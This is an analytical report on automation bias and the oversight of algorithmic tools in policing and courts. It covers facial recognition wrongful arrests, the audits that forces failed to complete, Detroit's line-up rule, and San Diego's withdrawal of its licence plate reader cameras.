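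Virginia introduced risk scores in 2003 so that judges could keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024), who found that judges often departed from the recommendations and that the scores' influence declined over time. A critic who feared growing automation bias would expect the opposite.

The departures weren't all improvements. Judges tended to give black offenders longer sentences than the tool's advice implied. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the advice, fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. Whether the judges were wrong depends on how much extra crime one would accept for less imprisonment, but the racial pattern is hard to defend.

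Some judges do override well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study of 62 bail judges in which a minority made better decisions than the algorithm. Those judges paid attention to aggravating details and violent charges that the algorithm's inputs did not capture. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, which did little to predict their behavior. All 62 had the same power to override, so the average result doesn't show which judges should have it and which probably shouldn't.

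### Child welfare staff and faulty scores

The most encouraging evidence for human override comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016, the county gave its child welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for risk. Staff could decline to investigate the highest-risk calls only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some inputs and shown staff the wrong scores. Most of the errors were small, but some were large.

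De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that staff saw on 11,802 referrals with the scores they should have seen. Among calls that displayed a score from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had relied only on the screen, they would have investigated calls with the same displayed score equally often. When social workers visited the families, more than half of those whose scores had been too low needed services, compared with 15% of the others. The staff had evidently noticed danger that the faulty scores missed.

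Staff were less good at noticing scores that were too high, and corrected them mainly in the highest band. Among calls that the software wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, staff still investigated 57%, compared with 66% of all calls with that mark. Some of those investigations may have been justified for other reasons, because even a correctly calculated score isn't proof of how much danger a child is in.

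For police work, this is the more worrying mistake, because a score that is too high, like a false face match, directs suspicion at someone who doesn't deserve it. People tend to correct the mistakes they most fear making. The hotline staff may have erred on the side of investigating because an unnecessary visit seemed less serious than leaving a child in danger. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations did the reverse, tending to discount those that were too harsh and go along with those that were too lenient for violent offences.

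### Why the results differ

The hotline staff did better than the face-matching volunteers mainly because they had more information. They had heard the call and could open the family's records, which still held the correct versions of the data the software had miscounted. The volunteers had only the two faces that the system had already compared. A reviewer who has no extra information can either agree with a more accurate system or make its decisions worse.

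Experience probably also helped, because the hotline staff had made these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who joined later, and had always worked with a score, would have caught as many errors. The tool gave no explanation of its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have satisfied staff and stopped them from looking at the original records.

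Workload matters because looking beyond the score takes time. Complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely more on automated advice, and a hotline worker with three times as many calls might have stopped opening the files. Staff declined to investigate about a third of the calls that required a supervisor's approval, so that requirement had less effect than one might expect, but it may help explain why they accepted so many scores that were too high.

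People also need to find out when they were wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well in an experiment where they learned immediately after each case whether they had been right. In similar experiments without this feedback, participants did considerably worse. Judges and police officers seldom get such quick or complete feedback.

Accountability can reduce automation bias, at least if people expect to explain their decisions to someone. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) describes a predictive policing experiment designed to create this pressure. Participants chose where to send a patrol, with a suggestion from an AI assistant, and believed that an intelligence chief would review their choices. In a real force, the effect would depend on what the chief criticized. An officer who expected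 criticism only for letting a suspect go would have little reason to question a match.

### What carries over to the police

Bail hearings and child welfare calls resemble police work only in some ways, so the Wisconsin judge's success in resisting poor recommendations and the hotline staff's success in noticing danger don't show that a detective would recognise a false match. A defence lawyer may tell a judge about the defendant's job and family before the judge decides, but a person whose photograph comes up in a retrospective search doesn't know about it and has nobody to speak for him. The Wisconsin judge also had a sworn police account of the arrest, whereas a detective may turn to facial recognition because she has no other lead.

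An officer who has stopped someone after a live alert is closer to the hotline worker, because she can ask questions and check documents. So is a detective who can investigate an alibi and read phone records. The evidence therefore supports giving reviewers separate information and time to use it, which matters more than a second look at the same two photographs.

The face-matching experiments involve a task that police do, but most participants were members of the public, and officers might do better or worse. Experience alone doesn't seem to help much. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which passport officers were no better than untrained people, although German passport officers outperformed novices in another study. Trained forensic examiners reliably do better, so a force that sends difficult matches to them has a stronger case for human review than one that lets any officer confirm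 matches on a phone.

People in uniform and the public may also differ in their attitudes to software. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on an aircraft identification task. One group followed wrong AI advice more than twice as often as the other. Results from online volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to people in uniform.

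Police could measure *w* and *c* themselves, but ordinary records would not be enough. If an operator rejects a true match, the wanted person walks away and nobody learns of the mistake. False alerts come to light more easily, but the Metropolitan Police had only ten in a year. A force would need around 100 to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the share that operators catch. It could get them by planting known false matches, as suggested earlier. For true matches, it could count how often operators reject alerts for the staff it already sends through the crowd on a test list.

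## What officers do with AI results in practice

Detectives have case files, colleagues and supervisors, which the volunteers in the face-matching experiments lacked. The best British evidence on whether detectives use these resources comes from the police inspectorate for England and Wales. It visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026, and reported that November on how police use retrospective facial recognition.

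### Intelligence or evidence

British police are supposed to treat a retrospective match as intelligence. They can use it to help decide whom to investigate, but it doesn't legally count as evidence of identity, so detectives should look for other evidence before arresting anyone.

Experienced investigators generally understood this, but less experienced ones "often had a weaker understanding", according to extracts in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Some didn't know they had to make further enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action as a result. Biometric Update adds that less experienced investigators are more likely to ask for searches, which means many matches go to the officers who know least about their limits.

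The Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database. About a third were wrong or unsure about whether a facial recognition match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

Only 13% of eligible users took part. If people interested in the subject were more likely to reply, the survey understates the confusion. It also covered people with access to the database, and most existing training is for them, so detectives who only receive the results may well know less.

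Poor images add to the risk. According to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, a summary of the Guardian's coverage, police had submitted blurred photographs and frames with several faces.

### What the searches achieve

HMICFRS's press notice *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* calls the software a potentially "valuable and proportionate investigative tool", and the inspectors did not want police to give it up. The software has reduced the need for media appeals, in which police circulate a picture and ask the public for a name. This protects privacy as well as saving time, because an appeal exposes the person in the picture to everyone who sees it, even if that person is innocent.

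The size of the benefit is harder to establish because forces often lacked the records to show it. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) gives some figures for London, which Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, obtained through an information request. The force received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects between April 2024 and March 2025 and identified 10,431 of them. About 20% of those identifications (2,126) came from software, and the rest came from people.

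Neville asks why the force is spending money on technology instead of staff. He founded the force's unit of "super-recognisers", officers with an exceptional memory for faces, so he has a stake in the answer. His figures don't show how many images went through the software, how many identifications were right or how long each one took. If the software produced its 2,126 names in a small fraction of the time officers needed, it could still be good value.

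### Audits that forces did not complete

Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their retrospective search records. The inspectors cited National Police Chiefs' Council figures on how the 43 forces in England and Wales did.

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
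| Sent an incomplete return or none | 22 |

At most 12 forces could therefore show that they had done the required checks. Even an audit that does all the required checks can miss mishandled searches in a force that makes few searches. Several forces made fewer than 1,000 searches in the year to March 2026, so if each search creates one record, their auditors would have to check ten records or fewer. If officers had mishandled one search in 20, a sample of ten would include no mishandled searches about 60% of the time. Two forces made more than 25,000 searches each, and at the same error rate their samples of about 250 would almost certainly include some mishandled searches.

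An auditor also can't check a search that nobody logged. In its response to the inspection, Big Brother Watch complains that people could become suspects with no record of why. The data protection regulator found a related gap at Greater Manchester Police, which had no policy for using the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

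Poor records also limit what anyone can conclude about bias. The inspectors could not tell whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. To do so, they would have needed to know which arrests began with a match, which of those were mistakes and what threshold applied at the time. The police chiefs had changed the threshold twice in 2024. The inspectors' uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that the bias did no harm.

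Several of the inspectors' 16 recommendations address these problems. They want officials to review the audit requirements by the end of June 2027, and they want the College of Policing to make sure by the same date that national training for investigators includes guidance on facial recognition. They want the police chiefs to specify by the end of that year what information forces must keep so that the results can be assessed. They also want the government to create independent oversight of every police use of facial recognition.

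Amanda Blakeman, the police chiefs' lead on the national database, replied that work was already under way in the areas the inspectors had highlighted. Better training should help officers who don't know the rule, but it may do less for a detective who knows it and is still sure that two photographs show the same man.

### A burglary in Milton Keynes

Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, was working at his parents' home in Southampton when police arrested him for a £3,000 burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, where he had never been. Wilding and Booth draw on documents from the case and Choudhury's own account in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*.

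The police had Choudhury's photograph because of an earlier wrongful arrest. In 2021, when he was at university in Portsmouth, somebody attacked him on a night out and the police arrested him. They took no further action but kept his picture in the database. Thames Valley Police later searched for the Milton Keynes burglar with an image from a security camera, and the software suggested Choudhury.

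The force says its investigating officers then compared the images themselves and judged that they showed the same person. Choudhury, who has a beard, describes the burglar as a clean-shaven youth of about 18 with lighter skin, a bigger nose and different eyes. The only resemblance he could see was their curly hair.

He showed the officers at his door evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. They handcuffed him anyway and held him for nearly ten hours. By his account, the officers who came to interview him said they had known he wasn't the suspect once they looked at the two pictures. The police released him at two in the morning.

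Thames Valley Police denies that the arrest was unlawful, saying it rested on the officers' own visual assessment. This is a poor defence of the human check, because the officers looked at the same faces as the software and the force's explanation mentions no other evidence against Choudhury. Under *O'Hara*, a constable needs reasonable grounds for suspicion. Choudhury is claiming damages, so a court may have to decide whether a resemblance was enough.

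The force also told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Both this and its other explanation could be true, since biased software could have suggested the wrong man and an officer could then have accepted the match. But the officer who answered his complaint saw no need to raise the case for wider learning within the force, saying that facial recognition was already under review at a strategic level. The force's detectives are unlikely to learn what they overlooked in this case from a review of national policy.

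### A bank fraud in North Dakota

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake identity card through Clearview AI's software. The search returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee (Gulf News, *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*).

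West Fargo's police chose not to send the facial recognition match to prosecutors but passed it to detectives in Fargo, according to Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors*. The Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that someone had also run the banks' surveillance pictures through the system. This mistake was serious because a fraudster can put anyone's photograph on a fake card, so even a correct match to the card would not have shown who was standing at the counter.

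Lipps became a suspect after a Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with her social media accounts and driving licence photograph, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). She alleges that the woman in the video had a different face, build and tattoos. Her complaint, as described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, adds that no bank witness had identified her and that nothing placed her in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles from her home.

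The police obtained a warrant, and US marshals arrested her on 14 July while she was babysitting. She spent more than three months in jail in Tennessee before her transfer to North Dakota. Court records indicate that unrelated probation violations were also a reason for part of this detention, so the match may not account for all of it. Her lawyer then produced bank records showing purchases she made in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. The detective, the prosecutors and a judge agreed to dismiss the charges, and she left jail around Christmas Eve.

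Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, admitted mistakes but did not apologise, because the investigation was still open. He said his department had not known that West Fargo was using facial recognition in the case and would not have allowed it. West Fargo's police said that Fargo had often asked to use their system. Ratanpal (2026) reported in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* that Lipps sued Fargo and the detective in September 2026. Her allegations about the detective's work remain unproven.

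People had several chances to prevent or shorten each detention.

| Stage | Alvi Choudhury | Angela Lipps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Police could have deleted his photograph after releasing him in 2021 | Police could have sent the surveillance pictures to the state's intelligence centre, as Fargo's protocol required |
| Comparing the faces | An officer could have noticed the beard and the difference in age | The detective could have asked which picture the software had matched |
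| Before the arrest | The detectives could have looked for anything that placed him in Milton Keynes | The detective could have checked where she was, and the judge could have asked before issuing a warrant |
| At the arrest | Officers could have checked his work meetings | Officers had a warrant and little reason to question it |
| In custody | Interviewers could have compared the pictures before he spent hours in a cell | Either state's authorities could have looked at her bank records months earlier |

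The most useful checks on this list did not require skill at comparing faces. Lipps's bank records and Choudhury's meetings were information the software did not use, like the family records that helped child welfare staff in Allegheny County notice faulty scores. Police had access to better evidence than the two photographs but did not look at it in time.

The Lipps case also gives reason to doubt that a judge asked for approval will catch what a detective misses. A judge who reads that a detective compared the pictures and recognised the suspect may not realise that the investigation started with software, or that the detective saw the software's match before comparing the pictures.

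### Counting wrongful arrests

Yu and Wessler, writing for the ACLU in April 2026, counted 14 people publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested by American police because of a false face match. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number at 15 that June. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine documented cases as of March.

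The totals presumably differ because people counting cases must judge whether each one is well enough documented and whether the match caused the arrest. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these totals, because there is no national count of searches or of the arrests that followed.

The true number is probably higher. People can join the list only after they learn that police used facial recognition, which can take years. Police detained Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma in June 2021 on warrants from Maryland, a state she had never visited, but her case joined the list only in April 2026. Some innocent people may also have pleaded guilty. An ACLU lawyer told Fortune (2024) that people often face strong pressure to plead guilty after a face match and a line-up.

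The list is better evidence of how the human checks failed. In at least seven cases, police went straight from the match to a photo line-up, and a witness picked the person the software had suggested. In others, including Williams's, the only confirmation was an officer's comparison of two photographs.

Officers also overlooked facts that should have stopped them. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, and Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for carjacking. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

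In Kimberlee Williams's case, the police couldn't properly weigh the facial recognition match because of how it reached them. A bank investigator sent a picture of the fraudster to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case.

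By then, one unverified match looked like two pieces of evidence, a recognition and an earlier investigation, so a detective in the second county might have thought that two sources pointed to Williams. Detectives can't apply a rule about face matches unless the name comes with a note of its source, the picture used in the search and the quality of that picture.

Officers misread the results of other tools as well. The Institute for Justice (2026), an American public-interest law firm, examined mistaken police actions involving licence plate readers and attributed about a third of them to the machines. In the rest, officers had entered the wrong information or misinterpreted the system's results.

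After an attempted carjacking, San Diego police searched for a red Alfa Romeo by its appearance because they had no plate number. The software found a different red Alfa Romeo that had been five miles away during the crime, and officers arrested all three people in it. As with a face match, the software had found something similar, and the officers treated it as the car they were looking for.

### Why a line-up is weak confirmation

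A corroboration rule requires officers to have independent evidence before they act on an AI recommendation. Many American police departments already tell officers not to rely on a facial recognition match alone. According to Lipps's complaint, West Fargo and North Dakota both had policies against relying exclusively on facial recognition, but the arrest went ahead anyway. *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) argues that such warnings don't work, and that some follow-up steps make the original result even less reliable.

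Detroit adopted a rule of this kind in 2019, when its Board of Police Commissioners approved the department's first facial recognition policy. According to BridgeDetroit, the policy restricted searches to violent crimes and home invasions, required an analyst and a supervisor to verify each match, and prohibited arrests based solely on a match. Detroit police arrested Woodruff in 2023, while this policy was in force.

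Police can easily satisfy a rule against relying "solely" on a match by holding a line-up. In the case of Robert Williams, whose arrest led to Detroit's later reforms, police showed six photographs to an employee of the shop that was robbed. The employee, who had not been there during the theft and knew the thief only from surveillance video, picked Williams. The police then had a match and an identification, but both rested on how much Williams looked like the man in the video.

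A line-up of this kind adds little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of all matches are correct, and a witness picks the real offender out of a line-up 80% of the time. If the suspect were instead an innocent man chosen at random, a witness who always picked someone from the six photographs would pick him one time in six. A pick would then raise the probability that the police had the right man from 50% to 83%.

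But when the software suggests an innocent man, it is because he looks like the offender, so the witness might pick him 70% of the time. Being picked then raises the probability that a suspect is guilty only from 50% to 53%. The witness's confidence may still impress a detective or a jury, although the line-up has added almost no evidence of guilt.

Phone records, fingerprints and bank records corroborate a face match better than a second officer's comparison of the faces. Looking like a thief doesn't make a man's phone more likely to have been near the scene of the theft, but it can mislead even an officer who compares the faces carefully.

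### Detroit after the settlement

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Under the agreement, police may not hold a line-up after a face match unless they also have independent and reliable evidence connecting the suspect to the crime. The ACLU (2024), which represented Williams, says a match and a line-up together can never be enough for an arrest warrant. This closes the gap in the 2019 policy, which let officers use a line-up as the only evidence besides the match.

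Other terms of the agreement cover cases where officers ignore the rule. Police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when facial recognition was used as evidence, so that defendants can challenge it, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Detroit also had to train its officers in the technology's risks and audit every case since 2017 where police used it to get an arrest warrant. If the audit found an arrest without independent evidence, the police had to notify a prosecutor. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, as ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* explains.

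Detroit police now hardly use the software. They made 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 total was 91% lower than in 2023, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. Only one of the nine produced a lead, whereas 60% of 115 requests in 2020 produced a possible match. All nine searches were for Black men, so any remaining errors still fall on one group.

The department attributes the decline to the stricter rules. This is plausible, since detectives may see less reason to run a search if they need other evidence before they can use its result in a line-up. But the settlement alone can't explain the decline. The police chief had announced tighter policies in August 2023, after Woodruff sued, and the department adopted the settlement's terms only in August 2024, when most of that year had passed.

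It is too early to tell how many wrongful arrests the rule has prevented. The ACLU's April 2026 list includes no Detroit arrest after February 2023, but it includes only three from the city since police there began using the software in 2017. At that rate, 20 months without another would not be surprising even if nothing had changed, and Kimberlee Williams's case shows how long an arrest can take to become public. The fall in searches is more persuasive evidence, because fewer searches give detectives fewer matches to misuse.

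Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records no searches that violated policy in 2025, up to 28 December. This is the department's own count, and it covers only searches, while the most important part of the settlement governs what detectives do afterwards. An officer could run a permitted search in a murder case and then hold a forbidden line-up without adding to the total.

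The department also has no figures on how often facial recognition has led to an arrest or conviction, so it can't show whether the stricter rule has left more violent crimes unsolved, which would be the strongest objection to the rule. The audit of past cases could supply some of the missing evidence, because it covers every warrant obtained with the software, including those for people who never sued or never learned why police suspected them. In 2026, the department told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but couldn't immediately provide a summary.

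## Whether councils and civilian boards enforce the limits they set

Detroit's rule on line-ups came from a lawsuit, and a federal court can enforce it. Most limits on police technology depend on whether the council or board that set them keeps checking compliance after the vote. San Diego has tested this kind of oversight more thoroughly than most American cities. Its council approved a network of AI cameras against its privacy board's advice, renewed the approval despite complaints, and withdrew it in November 2026.

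### How San Diego got its ordinance

Around 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors to measure traffic and parking. The Sustainability Department had proposed the lights, and police took well over a year to realise that 3,000 of them contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper history republished by PANA, an immigrant support group that opposed the cameras. Detectives began using the footage in 2018. Some of the footage later helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot dead a fleeing man. Residents learned of the police access only in 2019, and the city cut it off in 2020 after protests.

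The protests also led to a surveillance ordinance, which took effect in September 2022. It requires city departments to disclose their surveillance tools and report on how they use each one and how it affects people. The police listed more than 70 types of tools. La Jolla Light's *Pitch for smart streetlights from San Diego police gets resounding ‘no’* (2023) explains that these reports go to a volunteer Privacy Advisory Board, which can only make recommendations, before the City Council decides.

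### Good advice that the council rejected

In its first review, the board considered a police plan to put cameras back on 500 streetlights and add licence plate readers. In June 2023 the six members present voted unanimously to advise against the plan.

OB Rag's *San Diego’s Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023) reproduces the board's reasons. The police had not named a supplier for the plate readers, and had named the streetlight supplier, Ubicquia, only late in the process, when the board asked. The plan didn't address the AI's capabilities or risks, and it had no clear measures of success. Two absent board members disagreed in writing, saying the police had answered all their questions.

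In KPBS's *San Diego advisory board says ‘no’ to streetlight camera plan* (2023), board member Pegah Parsi complained that nobody knew how the supplier would share data with other police agencies. But Mayor Todd Gloria supported the plan, and the city budget already included $4 million to start it. The council gave final approval that November. Ubicquia supplied the cameras, and its subcontractor Flock Safety provided the software that reads number plates.

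Parsi had identified the problem before the cameras went up. Flock installed the system without switching on the setting that stops other agencies from searching the data. The police chief, Scott Wahl, says in ABC 10News' *San Diego Police Chief Wahl defends license plate camera readers* that audits caught this within two weeks. But KPBS's *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* reports that federal agencies and agencies outside California had access for months. KPBS counted nearly 13,000 searches by outside agencies, including the Border Patrol and the immigration enforcement agency ICE. A council with its own copy of the access log could have checked which account was right.

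The police also shared data with federal agencies 62 times in 2024, as they publicly disclosed in their annual surveillance report. A 2015 California law restricts such sharing. KPBS's *SDPD stops sharing data from controversial surveillance program* (2025) reports that the police ended the sharing in 2025 after the state attorney general's office told them they were probably breaking that law.

### Two decisions to keep the readers

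At its annual review of police surveillance tools in December 2025, the council approved all 54 use policies, 52 of them unanimously, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). The policy for smart streetlights passed 6–2, and the one for plate readers passed 5–3. A few days earlier, a member of the privacy board had said that the plate readers should come down unless the police adopted better safeguards.

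The police credited the plate readers with helping in more than 600 investigations and 420 arrests, and noted that vehicle theft fell by 20% between 2023 and 2024. Vehicle theft also fell across the United States in 2024, so the readers may explain only part of the drop. Councillors mostly accepted that the readers worked, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified recording everyone who drove past.

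The next attempt to remove the readers came during the June 2026 budget debate. Four of the nine members wanted to cancel the $2 million contract, one short of a majority, according to ABC 10News' *San Diego City Council approves balanced budget*. The council then unanimously passed a budget that kept the contract.

San Diego's budget vote was not a unanimous endorsement of the cameras. Opponents had proposed spending the money on libraries and recreation centres instead, and KPBS's *Some library hours restored in San Diego budget* (2026) quotes a councillor who called this "a false comparison". A budget vote can stop a police tool, but members must weigh the tool against everything else the city pays for. A separate vote on whether to permit the tool makes it easier to tell what each member thinks of it.

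### A search that nobody had discussed

Four days before the council's next review, KPBS's *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* (2026) revealed that internal investigators had used license plate readers to investigate an officer. They suspected him of having a sexual relationship with a domestic violence victim he had met on a call. In August 2025, a sergeant searched the data for the officer's personal car and the woman's car to find out whether the two had been in the same place. The police did not suspect the woman of any crime.

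The search found nothing, perhaps because the system kept data for only 30 days and the officer had visited her in March. Investigators still upheld six allegations against him. The police confirmed that they had used the readers in six internal investigations. Three searches produced nothing relevant, two supported officers' accounts and one confirmed misconduct.

The police said their rules allowed both searches. Their use policy permits access for "legitimate purposes" and their procedures permit it for "official investigations". Neither term is limited to crime. Both documents give examples, such as finding stolen cars and missing people, but say other uses are possible. The privacy board's vice chair, Ted Womack Jr., thought the search for the woman's car broke the policy.

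The police have a reasonable case if the policy is read literally, which is a criticism of the policy the council had approved. Its wording is so broad that the department's weekly audits could cover every search and still find few violations. The required case number would not help much either, since an internal investigation can have one too.

The search had a serious purpose. People who want stronger control of the police usually want them to investigate an officer who exploits a victim, so the search for the officer's car is easier to defend than the search for the victim's. A better policy could have distinguished suspects from other people and required a senior officer's approval before anyone searched for a victim or witness.

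The police union objected too. It said it had supported using the readers to fight crime, and that nobody had told it the department would use them in disciplinary cases. The department replied that the union had approved the technology in 2023.

### The votes of 16 November

By then, council support for the license plate readers was already falling. Councillor Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for them, changed his mind in October. In KPBS's *Councilman Whitburn calls for removal of Flock cameras after repeated support* (2026), he said he still believed the police used the readers responsibly, but that the Trump administration's immigration raids had made people afraid of the cameras. That made five votes against the readers, enough to withdraw permission, but the mayor could veto the decision, and overriding him would take six.

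Raul Campillo, another longtime supporter, provided the sixth vote after the report about the internal investigation. Gloria had said in October that politicians shouldn't make "life easier for criminals", but now announced he would not use his veto.

KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* reports that the council, with two members absent, voted 7–0 to withdraw permission for the plate readers and 5–2 to withdraw it for the smart streetlights. It renewed permission for dozens of other police tools. The police denied any misuse and said the cameras had helped solve 941 cases, make 706 arrests and recover 689 stolen vehicles since 2023. When a councillor asked why nobody had told the council that police could track people not suspected of a crime, Wahl said he didn't know.

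The police figures are good evidence that detectives found the readers useful. They don't show how many of those cases detectives would have solved without the readers. They also leave out mistakes, such as the arrest of the people in the wrong red Alfa Romeo.

San Diego's license plate cameras stayed on their poles after the vote, but by noon the next day every officer had lost access to the system except two administrators who were closing it down. That Friday, Flock said it had disconnected its services, according to HeadTopics' *San Diego's Flock license plate cameras officially shut off, company confirms*. Data police saved as evidence will remain, and the suppliers have promised to delete the rest. A police spokesperson said Ubicquia would take down the cameras at no cost.

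### What the ordinance added

A council can switch off cameras without a surveillance ordinance. San Diego cut off police access to its first streetlight cameras before it had one. The day after the 2026 vote, Santa Ana's council voted 6–0 to cancel its contracts with Flock and Motorola, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Ana suspends its Flock license plate reader camera system* (2026). Public anger about immigration enforcement was spreading through many cities, and San Diego's council might have yielded to it whatever rules it had.

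KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* reports that, under the ordinance, the council withdrew permission to use plate readers from any supplier, so the police would need a new vote before buying similar cameras elsewhere. Reno, Nevada, cancelled its Flock contract and switched to a competitor, Axon. Los Angeles police also dropped Flock over privacy concerns, then prepared to install hundreds of Axon readers. Changing suppliers may fix a badly designed database, but it won't satisfy people who object to police recording every passing car.

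The ordinance also guaranteed a yearly vote, which the council president moved up from December because of the news. Under San Diego's system, opponents needed five votes to withdraw permission and six to override a veto. Letting permission expire each year unless a majority renewed it would have been a small change, and it could have made the vote stronger. Supporters would then have needed five votes to keep the cameras. They had five in December 2025, but not after Whitburn changed sides.

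### Bodies with less power

Other cities have given councils and boards very different powers. The table shows each body's formal role and what happened when someone used it or tried to avoid it.

| Body | Formal role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego Privacy Advisory Board | Advises the council | Council approved the cameras against its advice |
| San Diego City Council | Approves tools, reviews them yearly and can withdraw permission | Withdrew permission after nearly three years of use |
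| Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission | Advises the council | City extended its Flock contract in 2025 |
| New York City Council, under the POST Act | Can read published policies, but has no vote on each tool | Police published policies and kept control of the tools |
| West Midlands data ethics committee | Advises the police | Opposed a tool for predicting violence |
| New Orleans City Council | Limits facial recognition by ordinance and receives reports | Police received live alerts outside the rules |
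| Quincy City Council | Oversees surveillance technology, with a hearing before a contract with a new supplier | Too new to judge |

New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 makes the police publish a policy on each surveillance technology and accept public comments before they use a new one. An inspector general checks whether they comply. The act doesn't require the council's approval, so the police can go ahead despite objections. Disclosure still helps campaigners, journalists and defence lawyers, who can't challenge a tool they don't know about. But it works only if the policies are specific, and a department can comply by describing several products in general terms.

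In England, an ethics committee advises West Midlands Police on data projects and publishes its advice. In 2020 it opposed a tool meant to predict who would commit serious violence, after the developers found a coding error that had made the tool seem much more accurate than it was. The committee could not have banned the tool, but its advice was influential partly because the tool was still in development and the force had little to lose by stopping.

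Oakland's commission has a stronger position than either, because police proposals must pass through it before they reach the elected council. But CBS News' *San Jose police changes its automated license plate reader policy* notes that Oakland extended its Flock contract in 2025. An advisory body can improve a contract without stopping it, so the extension alone doesn't show that the commission failed. A fair judgement would compare the first draft with the final terms.

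Quincy, Massachusetts, adopted its ordinance in November 2026. According to Boston 25 News, the ordinance gives the council greater oversight and requires a public hearing before the city signs a contract with a new surveillance company. The city had switched off its Flock cameras but left them in place, and the police chief, Mark Kennedy, still wanted plate readers from another supplier. He promised to listen to councillors and residents but said "ultimately the buck stops with me".

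He is right about the daily use of a system, since someone has to answer for how officers behave. But being responsible for using it well doesn't give him the right to decide whether the city should have it. One councillor told him that she trusted him but not the technology companies. A hearing lets her question those companies in public, though by itself it wouldn't let her refuse the contract.

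### Systems outside the rules

New Orleans restricted police use of facial recognition by ordinance, the strongest kind of limit. From 2022, the ordinance allowed police to search for particular suspects in violent crimes and required reports to the council. Yet a private non-profit, Project NOLA, ran its own facial recognition cameras around the city and sent live alerts to officers' phones. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests. The police chief paused them in 2025, shortly before a newspaper investigation made the arrangement public.

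The police hadn't bought the cameras, so a council that looked only at police contracts would have missed them. A rule on police *use* covers alerts from somebody else's system, but councillors can enforce it only if they know where each lead came from. Police reports to the council are little help if officers leave out the private alerts.

San Diego's police avoided review in a different way, probably within the rules. In December 2025, while the council was debating the plate readers, they signed a contract to try Flock Nova, which combines police records, video, emergency call data and other sources in one search. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the privacy board learned of the contract from a journalist four months later. The police said Nova was exempt because it only analysed data from tools the council had already approved. They never used Nova and said they had no plans to.

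This exemption is too broad for AI tools. A camera that records number plates and a police report that names a witness may each be acceptable, but software that connects them can reveal where the witness spends her evenings. The ordinance also doesn't let the board decide whether a tool is exempt. Tim Blood, the board's chair, told Axios that exempt tools never reach the board. The ordinance could still exempt ordinary spreadsheets but require police to send the board a one-page notice whenever they rely on the exemption.

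A council also has no power over cameras that belong to others. Flagstaff, Arizona, voted unanimously in December 2025 to end its programme of 11 plate readers, but the local university, state agencies and some private businesses kept theirs running, according to KNAU's *Flagstaff City Council ends automated license plate camera program* (2025). The vote therefore only partly protected drivers' privacy. The council could still forbid city police to search those other systems.

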